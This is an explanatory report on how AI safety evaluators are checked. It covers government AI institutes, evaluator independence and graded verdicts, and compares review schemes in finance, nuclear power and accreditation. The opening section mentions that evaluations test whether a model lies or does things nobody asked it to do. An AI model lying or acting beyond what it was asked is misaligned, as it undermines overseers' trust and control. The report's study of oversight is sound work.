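# Peer Review of AI Safety Evaluations: Independent Assessors and Graded Findings

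## Who checks the evaluators of AI systems

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system, or the company that builds it, could cause harm. The testers usually put questions or scenarios to the system and analyse the answers. They may want to know whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. Other evaluations look at the developer's safety procedures. Companies use the results to help decide whether to add safeguards, postpone a release or go ahead. An evaluator is an organisation that runs such tests or judges a developer's safety evidence. Its competence and honesty matter because its findings can influence which systems reach the public.

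Developers test their own models, and several kinds of outside evaluator test them too. Some of these are AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

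Non-profits are also part of the field, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took on the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside the company with some of the access its employees have. Academics evaluate models too. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* by Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on verification.

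### Evaluating a model and reviewing an evaluator

People use "audit" and "assessment" for both evaluations of a model or its developer and reviews of an evaluator or one of its evaluations.

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model illustrates the difference between evaluating a model and reviewing an evaluation. SecureBio evaluated the model's biology capabilities before its public release. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days, that it received four, and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Someone who compares the four days with that standard and asks how much to rely on the findings is reviewing the evaluation.

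Reviewing an organisation does not establish the quality of each evaluation it produces. An excellent team can produce a thin evaluation if a developer gives it only four days, and a careless team will sometimes get a number right. Public promises have mostly concerned the evaluation of developers. In late September 2026, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) discussed who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

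### Four ways to review an evaluator

In mutual evaluation, member bodies take turns assessing one another using the same criteria and procedure. If AI institutes did this, assessors from Canada and Singapore might spend two weeks at the Japanese institute, read its test records, interview its staff and write a report. A year later, Japanese assessors would do the same in Canada. Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, review one another in this way. Peers understand the work, and no government has to submit to an outside authority. But assessors who expect to be assessed in return have a motive to be lenient.

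Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. For example, a laboratory that tests drinking water applies to an accreditation body, whose assessors examine its equipment, records and staff training before recognising it for particular tests. The recognition covers only those tests and does not guarantee any single result.

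California has moved some way towards a system like this for AI. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One concerns standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority designates or licenses to verify the safety of AI systems or developers. The other creates a registry of evaluators, though a registry need not involve any judgement of competence. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit, which suggests that the criteria an accreditor would apply are still missing.

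In an inspection, an oversight body with legal powers selects and examines samples of an evaluator's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American accounting firms this way, checking whether the evidence in selected audit files supported the auditor's opinion. Because the inspectors choose the audits, a firm cannot show only its best work. The inspectors also need not fear that the firm will later review them. AI evaluation has no such inspectorate. NPR reported in late September 2026 that no law required developers to undergo third-party evaluation, so an inspectorate would also lack a legal basis. The European Union's AI Act recommends such evaluation to large developers.

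The simplest way to check an evaluation is to repeat its tests. If one team reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and another gets 55% with the same model and tasks, they can look for the cause, perhaps a difference in the time limit, prompts or scoring. In a narrower form, the back-check, someone repeats part of an assessor's work on cases that the assessor cannot predict. Repeating tests requires no authority over the evaluator, but it does require access to the same version of the model, which the developer controls. It also misses any flaw that both teams share, such as badly chosen tasks, which can make a result meaningless even when careful teams agree on it.

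### The International Network and what it does

The obvious candidate to organise reviews among governments began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has a longer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, launched the plan for it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding document and looked like possible members, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts, but in September 2024 the US government confirmed Kenya as the last member for the time being. Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union.

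The Network's members set themselves modest aims. Their mission statement, which the Canadian government published as ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the Network as a "forum" and lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its areas of work. Under testing, it lists joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". It includes nothing about reviewing members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed just before the first meeting that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or taking decisions, and that it was more a gathering of entities than an entity itself. They recommended a secretariat and tiers of membership, with voting rights for core members.

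The Network has since turned to the science of measurement. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members adopted the present name and Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later they published a list of points they agreed on. Evaluators should state their objectives before they start, report each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty, and describe their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much evaluators should disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

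The first guidance document came in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul. It covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, logs and debugging, and elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The members addressed it to third-party evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A mutual evaluation would need common methods of this kind, because assessors cannot judge a peer without agreed criteria. The members have also run joint tests, in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. Repeating a test this way checks the test more than the institutes that run it.

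None of these documents sets up a scheme in which AI institutes assess or grade one another. At the end of 2026 the Network ran no such scheme, and no other body appears to run one. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026 and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but this cooperation does not involve either institute assessing the other.

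Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. They recognised the Network's part in making results more comparable, called for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They created no procedure for checking the evaluators. Only four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed.

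In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI with strong hacking abilities and keep a registry of security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The standards would apply to organisations that test such models as well as those that build them. This is still a proposal, and it concerns containment, which is a small part of what makes an evaluator good.

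A difficulty that Adan and colleagues raised about exchanging results may partly explain the gap. Companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew the findings would be shared, and governments might withhold anything that touches national security. A mutual evaluation would be more intrusive than an exchange of results, because the visiting assessors would also want to read transcripts and test designs, some of them secret, for models that belong to someone else.

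### Financial, personal, organisational and working ties

The value of any review depends on its assessors' independence, meaning that they have no ties that could influence their verdict. The same question of independence arises when an evaluator judges a developer, and most of the evidence on AI so far concerns evaluators rather than the people who review their work.

An evaluator may have financial ties to the company it examines, such as fees, shares or other business. Accenture, for example, also helps Anthropic promote its tools to corporate customers. Less obvious benefits matter too. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Apart from these benefits, it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees.

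Some evaluators have personal ties to AI companies through friendships, shared offices and careers. METR disclosed that some people who worked directly on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, found recurring names on the boards of member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1 (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, gave NPR the counter-argument that evaluators need expertise, and that people with expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. In such a small field, excluding everyone with a past connection could leave nobody competent to do the work.

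Organisational ties concern who owns, governs or directs the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) demands, among other things, that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them. A government institute may have ties to ministers instead. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two presidential appointees, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official cited coordination problems as the reason, but the move would put the testers closer to the people who set policy on the industry.

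Working ties concern who grants the evaluator access, who sets the scope, and who decides what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer can still depend on it in these ways. Developers decide who receives access to their models and in what form, according to literature surveyed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment or its credibility.

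AISI shows how far this dependence can go. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and its authority comes from the British state. Yet in September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities deemed them secure. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration reversed this in October. When Bloomberg pressed Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on whether the arrangement would last, he conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

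Political and ideological commitments can arise in all of these cases. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An assessor can sell her shares, but nobody can ask her to give up a belief that AI is an existential danger or that fear of it is overblown.

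### Graded and defensible verdicts

Assessors' findings differ in how much judgement they involve. A measurement gives a quantity. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the commercial firm Scale AI, in partnership with CAISSI, tested about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions with possible dangerous uses, and that the best model answered with roughly 67% accuracy. A pass/fail decision compares such a figure with a threshold. A graded verdict places the finding on an ordered scale of several steps, such as low to high or A to F.

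To call a model's chemical risk "high", an assessor has to interpret the 67% in light of how well the safeguards work, who will have access, and how much the answers would help a novice. This makes the grade useful to a minister or board that cannot weigh those matters itself, and it allows comparison between models that were given different tests. But someone must decide where each grade begins, which the measurement does not settle. Grades also have an order but no fixed distances between them, so the step from B to C need not equal the step from C to D, and an average of grades may mean very little.

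Even a pass-or-fail judgment can go wrong without clear criteria. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Human gold standards are built, not given* imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a benefit but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice would miss the deadline. Neither reviewer made a mistake, but they are judging different things. If both had overlooked the missing deadline, they would have agreed and been wrong.

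A verdict is defensible if others can check its criteria and evidence, a second competent assessor would probably reach it, and the assessor's own interests don't explain it. In the chatbot example, open criteria let an outsider notice that the scoring rules omit the deadline, which agreement among reviewers would not reveal. But fully disclosing a test for biological weapons could itself be harmful. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency with selective disclosure, under which evaluators withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest. An assessor with the right clearance could still check the withheld details, though the public could not.

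A rating scale can force assessors to give verdicts they cannot defend. An assessor who has had four days and half the documents may have no sound basis for choosing either "low" or "high". *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that regulators accept insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company cannot obtain a pass by withholding information. A related approach is to grade the audit separately from its subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, does this with "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. A company could therefore receive a favourable finding at a low level of assurance.

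An honest assessor can still have a stake in the grade. Suppose an evaluator gives a developer a B, believes the grade is deserved, and hopes for early access to the developer's next model. The grade may be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether the hope for access influenced it. A second assessor could help, provided that assessor is not also hoping for early access to the model.

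## How mutual evaluation works in finance, nuclear power and accreditation

AI institutes do not assess one another, but members of other international bodies have assessed each other for decades. Their written procedures specify who picks the assessors, what the reviewed member can contest and who can read the findings. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has some of the most detailed procedures, and it also grades its findings. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it now also works against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members and a common standard of 40 Recommendations.

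FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, under procedures it updated in October of that year (FATF, 2024). It has amended them since, most recently in June 2026, but the web page for the current version describes the same basic design, with a six-year cycle and three years for each country to fix its deficiencies (FATF, 2022). Regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also carry out evaluations, and in principle they should use the same or similar procedures, according to FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023). FATF and the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering jointly evaluated Singapore under the new process in 2025 and 2026.

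### Assessors and the burden of proof

FATF's president confirms the assessment team, normally at least seven months before the site visit. A team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law-enforcement expert. Most are officials from member countries, and all must first pass a training course. The assessed country has no say in the choice, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. Singapore's assessors came from Australia, China, India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) lists their names and employers.

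A formula sets how many assessors, reviewers and follow-up experts each member must supply, and any member that has not supplied its share by June 2031 will have to pay a charge.

Before seeing confidential documents, each participant in a FATF evaluation signs an agreement that requires them to disclose any potential bias, or any conflict between the task and their professional or private interests. The procedures do not list disqualifying ties, specify what should follow a disclosure, or bar an assessor whose own country is next in line for review. FATF relies instead on having many people check each assessment. An assessor who wanted to favour Singapore would have to get the biased finding past five colleagues from other countries, a set of separate reviewers and then the whole membership.

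The burden is on the country to show that it complies with the standards and that its system works. If it misses its deadlines and FATF cannot postpone the report, the assessors can finish it with the information they have. A government therefore gains little by withholding information.

About seven months before the visit, the country answers a questionnaire on changes to its laws and describes its risks as it sees them. Other members report how well it has cooperated with them, and the country can respond. The team then drafts a scoping note on the areas it will examine most closely. It should try to agree the note with the country, but the team makes the final decision.

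The assessors examine the laws from documents, criterion by criterion, and send the country a first draft about five months before the visit. They send a second draft, with preliminary ratings, two months later. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count towards a rating, so assessors may mention a bill still before parliament but must not give credit for it. Any outsider can check whether they followed this rule.

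### The visit, the draft and the debate

The site visit typically takes 13 to 16 working days. Singapore's took 14, from 1 to 18 July 2025. The assessors spend most of that time meeting ministries, police, supervisors and banks. They should be able to meet a bank alone if they suspect that an official's presence would make it less open. Under the procedures, they should avoid narrow comparisons with how things work in their own countries. In the last two or three days they agree preliminary ratings among themselves, and before leaving they give the country a written summary of their main findings.

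At least 29 weeks then pass before the members debate the report. The country comments on two drafts, and with each draft the team should explain which of the country's evidence it disregarded and why. The second draft also goes to reviewers, generally three, from countries other than the assessors'. The reviewers of Singapore's report came from Finland, Israel and the World Bank. Reviewers check whether the analysis supports the ratings, whether the assessors interpreted the standards correctly and whether the report is consistent with earlier decisions.

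These reviewers cannot change the report, but the assessors and the country both see their comments, and the team must respond to every substantive one. The reviewers work from the country's submissions and the draft and do not repeat the interviews, so they would probably not find out if the assessors misheard an official or never met the right one.

The assessors and the country meet in person to settle as many disagreements as they can. The draft goes to all members six weeks before the plenary, the meeting where they take decisions. A working group narrows the disagreements to about five issues, and never more than seven. The plenary then spends three or four hours on the report. The assessed country may speak but has no vote, and only a consensus of the other members can overrule the assessors.

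This makes both harsh and lenient grades hard to change. A few friendly members cannot overturn a harsh grade, and a single one can block the consensus needed to lower a lenient grade. The final grades therefore depend heavily on the six people who wrote the draft.

After a report is adopted, members and regional bodies have two weeks to object in writing that it has a serious problem of quality or consistency. An objection goes further only if at least two parties other than the assessed country identify the same specific concern and the problem threatens the credibility of "the FATF brand as a whole".

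### Two rating scales

FATF gives each country two sets of grades. Grades on the 40 Recommendations measure technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and institutions exist. Grades on 11 "immediate outcomes" measure effectiveness, meaning whether the system produces results. Both scales have four steps, which FATF's assessment methodology defines as follows.

| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
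|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Outcome achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Not achieved, or only to a negligible extent; fundamental improvements needed |

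Singapore was compliant with 24 Recommendations, largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with two. On effectiveness, it received seven grades of "substantial" and four of "moderate", with none at the top or bottom of the scale. The full list of ratings is in FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026).

A country can score differently on the two scales for the same subject. Singapore's money laundering offence was rated fully compliant, but its investigations and prosecutions were rated only "moderate". The police had opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, over 80% of them after complaints from victims of online fraud. The conviction rate was 82%. But most penalties fell on low-level "money mules", who move funds for others, and there were far fewer investigations into corruption,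 tax crime and trade-based laundering.

Singapore earned "substantial" for asset recovery. The authorities had seized close to 6.3 billion Singapore dollars (4.7 billion US dollars) and achieved a 61% rate of seizure to confiscation, but FATF notes that a small number of large cases largely drove these results. A reader can check these figures but cannot derive the grades from them. Another competent team might have given less credit for a record that rests on a few big cases, or more credit for 11,000 investigations. The rules require assessors to weigh each country's risks and context, which is sensible but leaves them a lot of room for judgment. Researchers have since tested how consistent FATF's ratings are.

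Grades can also change because the standard changes. After its 2016 evaluation, Singapore received upgrades on two Recommendations about who really owns companies and trusts, to "largely compliant" and "compliant". In 2026 both were rated "partially compliant" again. FATF had tightened both Recommendations in 2022 and 2023, so the lower grades alone do not show that Singapore's performance worsened or that the earlier assessors were lenient.

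### Publication and follow-up

FATF publishes every evaluation of a member, and a country that does not allow timely publication can face the special review that FATF otherwise reserves for the worst results. The plenary adopted Singapore's report in February 2026, and FATF published it on 6 May. The same day, Singapore's Ministry of Finance (2026) announced that the evaluation had "strongly affirmed" the country's system, under the headline *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime according to international body*. FATF had written that the system "must be sharper" in producing consistent results. The report offers support for both statements, and because it is public, anyone can check them against it.

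A country's grades determine its follow-up. It goes into enhanced follow-up if, for example, it has five or more "partially compliant" ratings, one "non-compliant" rating, six or more outcomes rated "moderate", or one rated "low". A "partially compliant" rating on any of six core Recommendations is also enough. Singapore had four outcomes rated "moderate", and its two weak Recommendations were not among the six, so it went into regular follow-up.

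In enhanced follow-up, experts from other members check the country's progress. Singapore, by contrast, has three years to complete 12 priority actions and will then report on itself. FATF will circulate the part of that self-assessment on effectiveness without analysing it, unless the plenary asks for more.

FATF refers countries with the worst results, such as six outcomes at "low", to its International Co-operation Review Group. A country still in this process after an observation period, generally one year, must make a political commitment to a plan, and FATF publicly names it as under review, which journalists call the grey list. If the country then makes too little progress, FATF can ask its members to have their banks apply extra checks, and later call for countermeasures. Members that fail to complete their priority actions face a ministerial-level visit, then a public statement,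 and finally possible suspension.

The Global NPO Coalition on FATF, which represents non-profits, has long argued that this pressure leads governments to suppress legitimate charities during follow-up and grey-listing. According to the coalition's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025), FATF responded with new procedures to prevent these unintended consequences.

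### Nuclear operators and confidential reviews

The nuclear power industry adopted peer review after major accidents. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Both organisations review power stations rather than governments.

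In a WANO review, experienced staff from other operators spend two or three weeks at a station. They watch control-room shifts, maintenance and training, and compare what they see with WANO's performance objectives. They report strengths and areas for improvement to the station's managers. WANO also gives the station an overall assessment, but neither the assessment nor the report is for the public. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four.

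INPO visits American plants about every two years and grades them from 1 (the best) to 5. It gives the grade to the utility's chief executive and does not publish it. A poor grade can still embarrass the chief executive, because INPO has shared the results with the assembled heads of the other utilities. It can also raise the utility's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets them.

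Private criticism from peers carried much more force at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the regulator had closed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant to its owner without result. After the shutdown INPO took its complaint to the company's board, and the top executives left. This is a single case, and INPO's confidentiality makes it hard to collect others.

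INPO gave some of its reports to the regulator on condition that they stay confidential. A campaign group sued to obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, but in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the regulator, reasoning that companies may stop volunteering information if the government publishes it.

### IAEA missions without grades

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear plants through its Operational Safety Review Teams and national regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The regulatory reviews are the closer parallel to reviewing an AI institute, because both examine a body that assesses others. A state invites the review and first assesses itself. Senior regulators from other countries and IAEA staff then spend around two weeks comparing the state's laws and its regulator's practice with the IAEA's safety standards.

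IAEA review teams issue recommendations where the regulator falls short of a requirement, suggestions where it could do better, and notes of good practice that others might copy. They give no overall grade and do not rank countries. A follow-up mission checks what the state has done, but the IAEA would not penalize a state that ignored the advice. Reports on plants become public after 90 days unless the state asks the IAEA to keep them restricted.

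Without a grade, a host government has less to dispute, and its staff have less reason to hide problems from the reviewers. But an outsider who reads two reports with 15 recommendations each cannot easily tell whether the two regulators are equally good. The reviews are also voluntary, so a government with a weak regulator can decline to invite one. European Union governments, however, must invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years.

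### Accreditation bodies that assess one another

Accreditation bodies also check one another's work, under two international standards. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body, among other things, to be impartial, use competent assessors and not sell consultancy to the bodies it accredits. ISO/IEC 17040 sets out how peers should assess one another.

Evaluators from other accreditation bodies read the reviewed body's files and interview its staff. They also accompany its assessors on a laboratory visit and watch them work, which produces direct evidence of how the reviewed body assesses others. FATF's process has no real equivalent to this step. The evaluators report non-conformities, the reviewed body has to correct them, and a council of members then decides whether it may join or stay in the arrangement for a given kind of work, such as testing or calibration. The council gives no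 intermediate grades. The cycle repeats at least every four years.

Membership has commercial value because members accept one another's accreditations, so a Japanese exporter's test certificate can count in Germany without a second test. For about two decades, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum each ran a global arrangement. The two organisations agreed to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated from January 2026. Regional groups carry out most of the evaluations, and the global body evaluates the regional groups.

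### Cybersecurity reviews between EU states

Article 19 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, sets out how member states can review one another's authorities and capabilities. Participation is voluntary. At least two other states designate the cybersecurity experts who carry out a review, using criteria that the member states set jointly. The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, take part only as observers.

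The directive is more specific about conflicts of interest than FATF's procedures are. Before a review starts, states must disclose any risk of a conflict involving the designated experts to the other states, the Commission, ENISA and the group in which they all meet. The reviewed state may object to an expert, on "duly substantiated grounds", to the state that chose that expert. But the directive does not specify who decides if that state disagrees.

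The reviewed state keeps a good deal of control. It can withhold classified information, attach its comments to the report, and decide whether to make the report public. Reviewers make recommendations but do not give grades. Nobody may review the same matters again for two years unless the state requests or agrees to it.

| Scheme | Who appoints the assessors | Who may object to them | Graded? | Public? | After a bad result |
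|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | FATF's president, from officials whom members offer | The reviewed country has no say | Yes, on two four-step scales | Yes | Closer monitoring, public listing, calls for countermeasures |
| WANO | WANO, from other operators' staff | No published rule | Overall assessment, confidential | No | Pressure from peers and a follow-up review |
| INPO | INPO, from its own staff and other utilities | No published rule | Yes, 1 to 5 | No | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums |
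| IAEA missions | The IAEA, in consultation with the host | The host, during that consultation | No | Usually, unless the host state objects | A follow-up mission; no penalty |
| Accreditation bodies | The regional or global accreditation group | The reviewed body, with reasons | No; in or out for each kind of work | Membership is public, full reports usually are not | Suspension or loss of recognition |
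| NIS2, Article 19 | At least two other EU states | The reviewed state, with reasons | No | Only if the reviewed state agrees | Recommendations only |

### Candour and publicity

The usual defence of secret reviews is that people admit more when only their peers will hear it. A shift supervisor, for example, will probably tell a colleague from another plant about a near-miss that she would keep from a newspaper. This is plausible, and the American court accepted a version of it, but none of these rulebooks can show how much more reviewers learn when reviews are secret. That would require comparing similar reviews with and without publication.

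Secrecy also prevents the public from telling a strict scheme from a lenient one, since both report that reviews took place and that operators are improving. INPO has strong reasons to avoid leniency, because a regulator can close a plant and an insurer pays for accidents. A confidential scheme without such outside pressure would have much less reason to be strict.

FATF keeps working documents, comments and deliberations confidential but publishes the final report. This compromise seems reasonable for AI institutes, and it fits the selective disclosure that Canada's institute favours. But combining publication with grades and penalties changes how the reviewed body behaves. A country that bears the burden of proof and expects a public grade has strong reason to show its best cases and dispute each rating, and its officials have less reason to volunteer a failure that the assessors have not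 noticed.

NIS2's solution seems to serve outsiders worst, because a state can publish the flattering reports and withhold the others. A better rule might let the reviewed body propose cuts on security grounds but have someone else decide.

### Where practice can depart from the rules

In practice, assessments can depart from written procedures even on simple points, as Singapore's did. FATF expects the main report to be 100 pages or less and the technical annex to be up to 60. Singapore's main report is more than 200 pages long and its annex about 90. Reports should ordinarily be published within six weeks of adoption if nobody raises a concern, but Singapore's took more than nine. None of this suggests anything improper, but if the rules are a poor guide to a report's length, they are also a poor guide to harder matters, such as how firmly an assessor resists pressure from a minister.

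The most informative parts of the process are confidential. Outsiders cannot see the initial ratings, so they do not know how many rose between the first draft and the plenary. They also cannot see whether the assessors accepted the reviewers' criticisms, or whether delegations promised each other support. FATF could publish the first-draft ratings beside the final ones without exposing any secret about the country. Assessors might then write gentler first drafts, but researchers could at least study how the ratings changed.

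### Copying these schemes for AI

Two proposals from 2023 drew on bodies like these. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager et al., 2023) described four possible institutions. One would set international safety standards for advanced AI, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper cited FATF among existing organisations with similar functions.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea further. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose regulation of AI meets an international minimum, leaving the inspection of companies and models to each state. Participating states would refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also restrict exports to them of inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal is based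 partly on FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

FATF is worth studying because its standard now reaches most of the world, although it has no treaty behind it and began with a small group of rich countries. Certifying states would also avoid part of the secrecy problem, because assessors could examine a regulator's work without handling a company's model.

But the analogy is weak in several places. FATF's assessors apply a detailed standard that governments have revised for more than three decades, whereas the International Network has no common criteria for what a competent AI institute must do, let alone for telling a "substantial" one from a "moderate" one.

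The slow pace of mutual evaluation is another difficulty. FATF evaluated Singapore against the standards as they stood on 1 November 2024, 15 months before the plenary debated the report, and the next evaluation is about six years away. Money laundering laws change slowly enough for that schedule, but an AI institute's methods from 15 months ago may include tests that current models pass easily. Reviews of AI institutes would have to happen much more often or concentrate on things that last longer, such as independence, record-keeping and the ability to correct mistakes.

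There may also be too few peers. Singapore's evaluation used assessors from six countries and reviewers from two others. The same arrangement inside the Network would involve nine of its ten members, including the one under review, and several of those have small institutes or lack one with much testing experience. Members would soon be judging the people who had just judged them. Outside reviewers could help, as the World Bank's did for Singapore, but AI has no obvious equivalent institution.

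FATF's penalties depend on banks, which tend to avoid customers from listed countries because they fear losing access to the dollar and the euro. Trager and colleagues would rely on restrictions on trade and chips instead. This could work against a small state that wants to import AI. It seems much less likely to work against the United States or China, which have most of the leading developers and could manage without a certificate.

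The nuclear schemes depend on a shared interest that AI companies only partly have. An accident at one reactor can close the others, and American utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers when they set up INPO, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. AI companies do compete, and disclosing their mistakes can reveal how their next product works. A serious AI accident might give them the same sense of common danger that Three Mile Island gave the utilities, but only after the harm was done.

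The accreditation model requires less than the others, with no grades and no penalties beyond the loss of recognition. Its most useful step, watching assessors at work, would transfer directly to AI evaluation. Canadian assessors could sit with a Japanese team while it tests a model and see how the team handles an ambiguous result, though they would need the developer's permission to be in the room.

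## Independence rules written for AI evaluators

Evaluators and governments have begun to write rules on who may assess an AI developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, published the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. American accountants also wrote their own auditing standards for most of the twentieth century, until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds.

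Evaluators apply AEF-1 to themselves by answering the standard's checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. The value of the answers depends on the evaluator's honesty and on whether the checklist covers the right things. Most of the argument about AEF-1 has been over what the checklist covers.

### Control and disclosure under AEF-1

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's subsidiary therefore cannot independently evaluate its parent. The rule is harder to apply to a separate firm that earns most of its income from one developer. The developer cannot give that firm orders, but the firm might not survive losing the contract, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this amounts to financial control.

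Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator and shares that a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant holds directly. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

An evaluator with such a tie can meet the disclosure requirement by disclosing it, which leaves readers to decide how much the tie matters. FATF also relies on disclosure, but its reviewers and members then examine each draft. AI evaluations usually lack this second stage, so readers who learn of a conflict often have no other check to rely on.

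### The September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators

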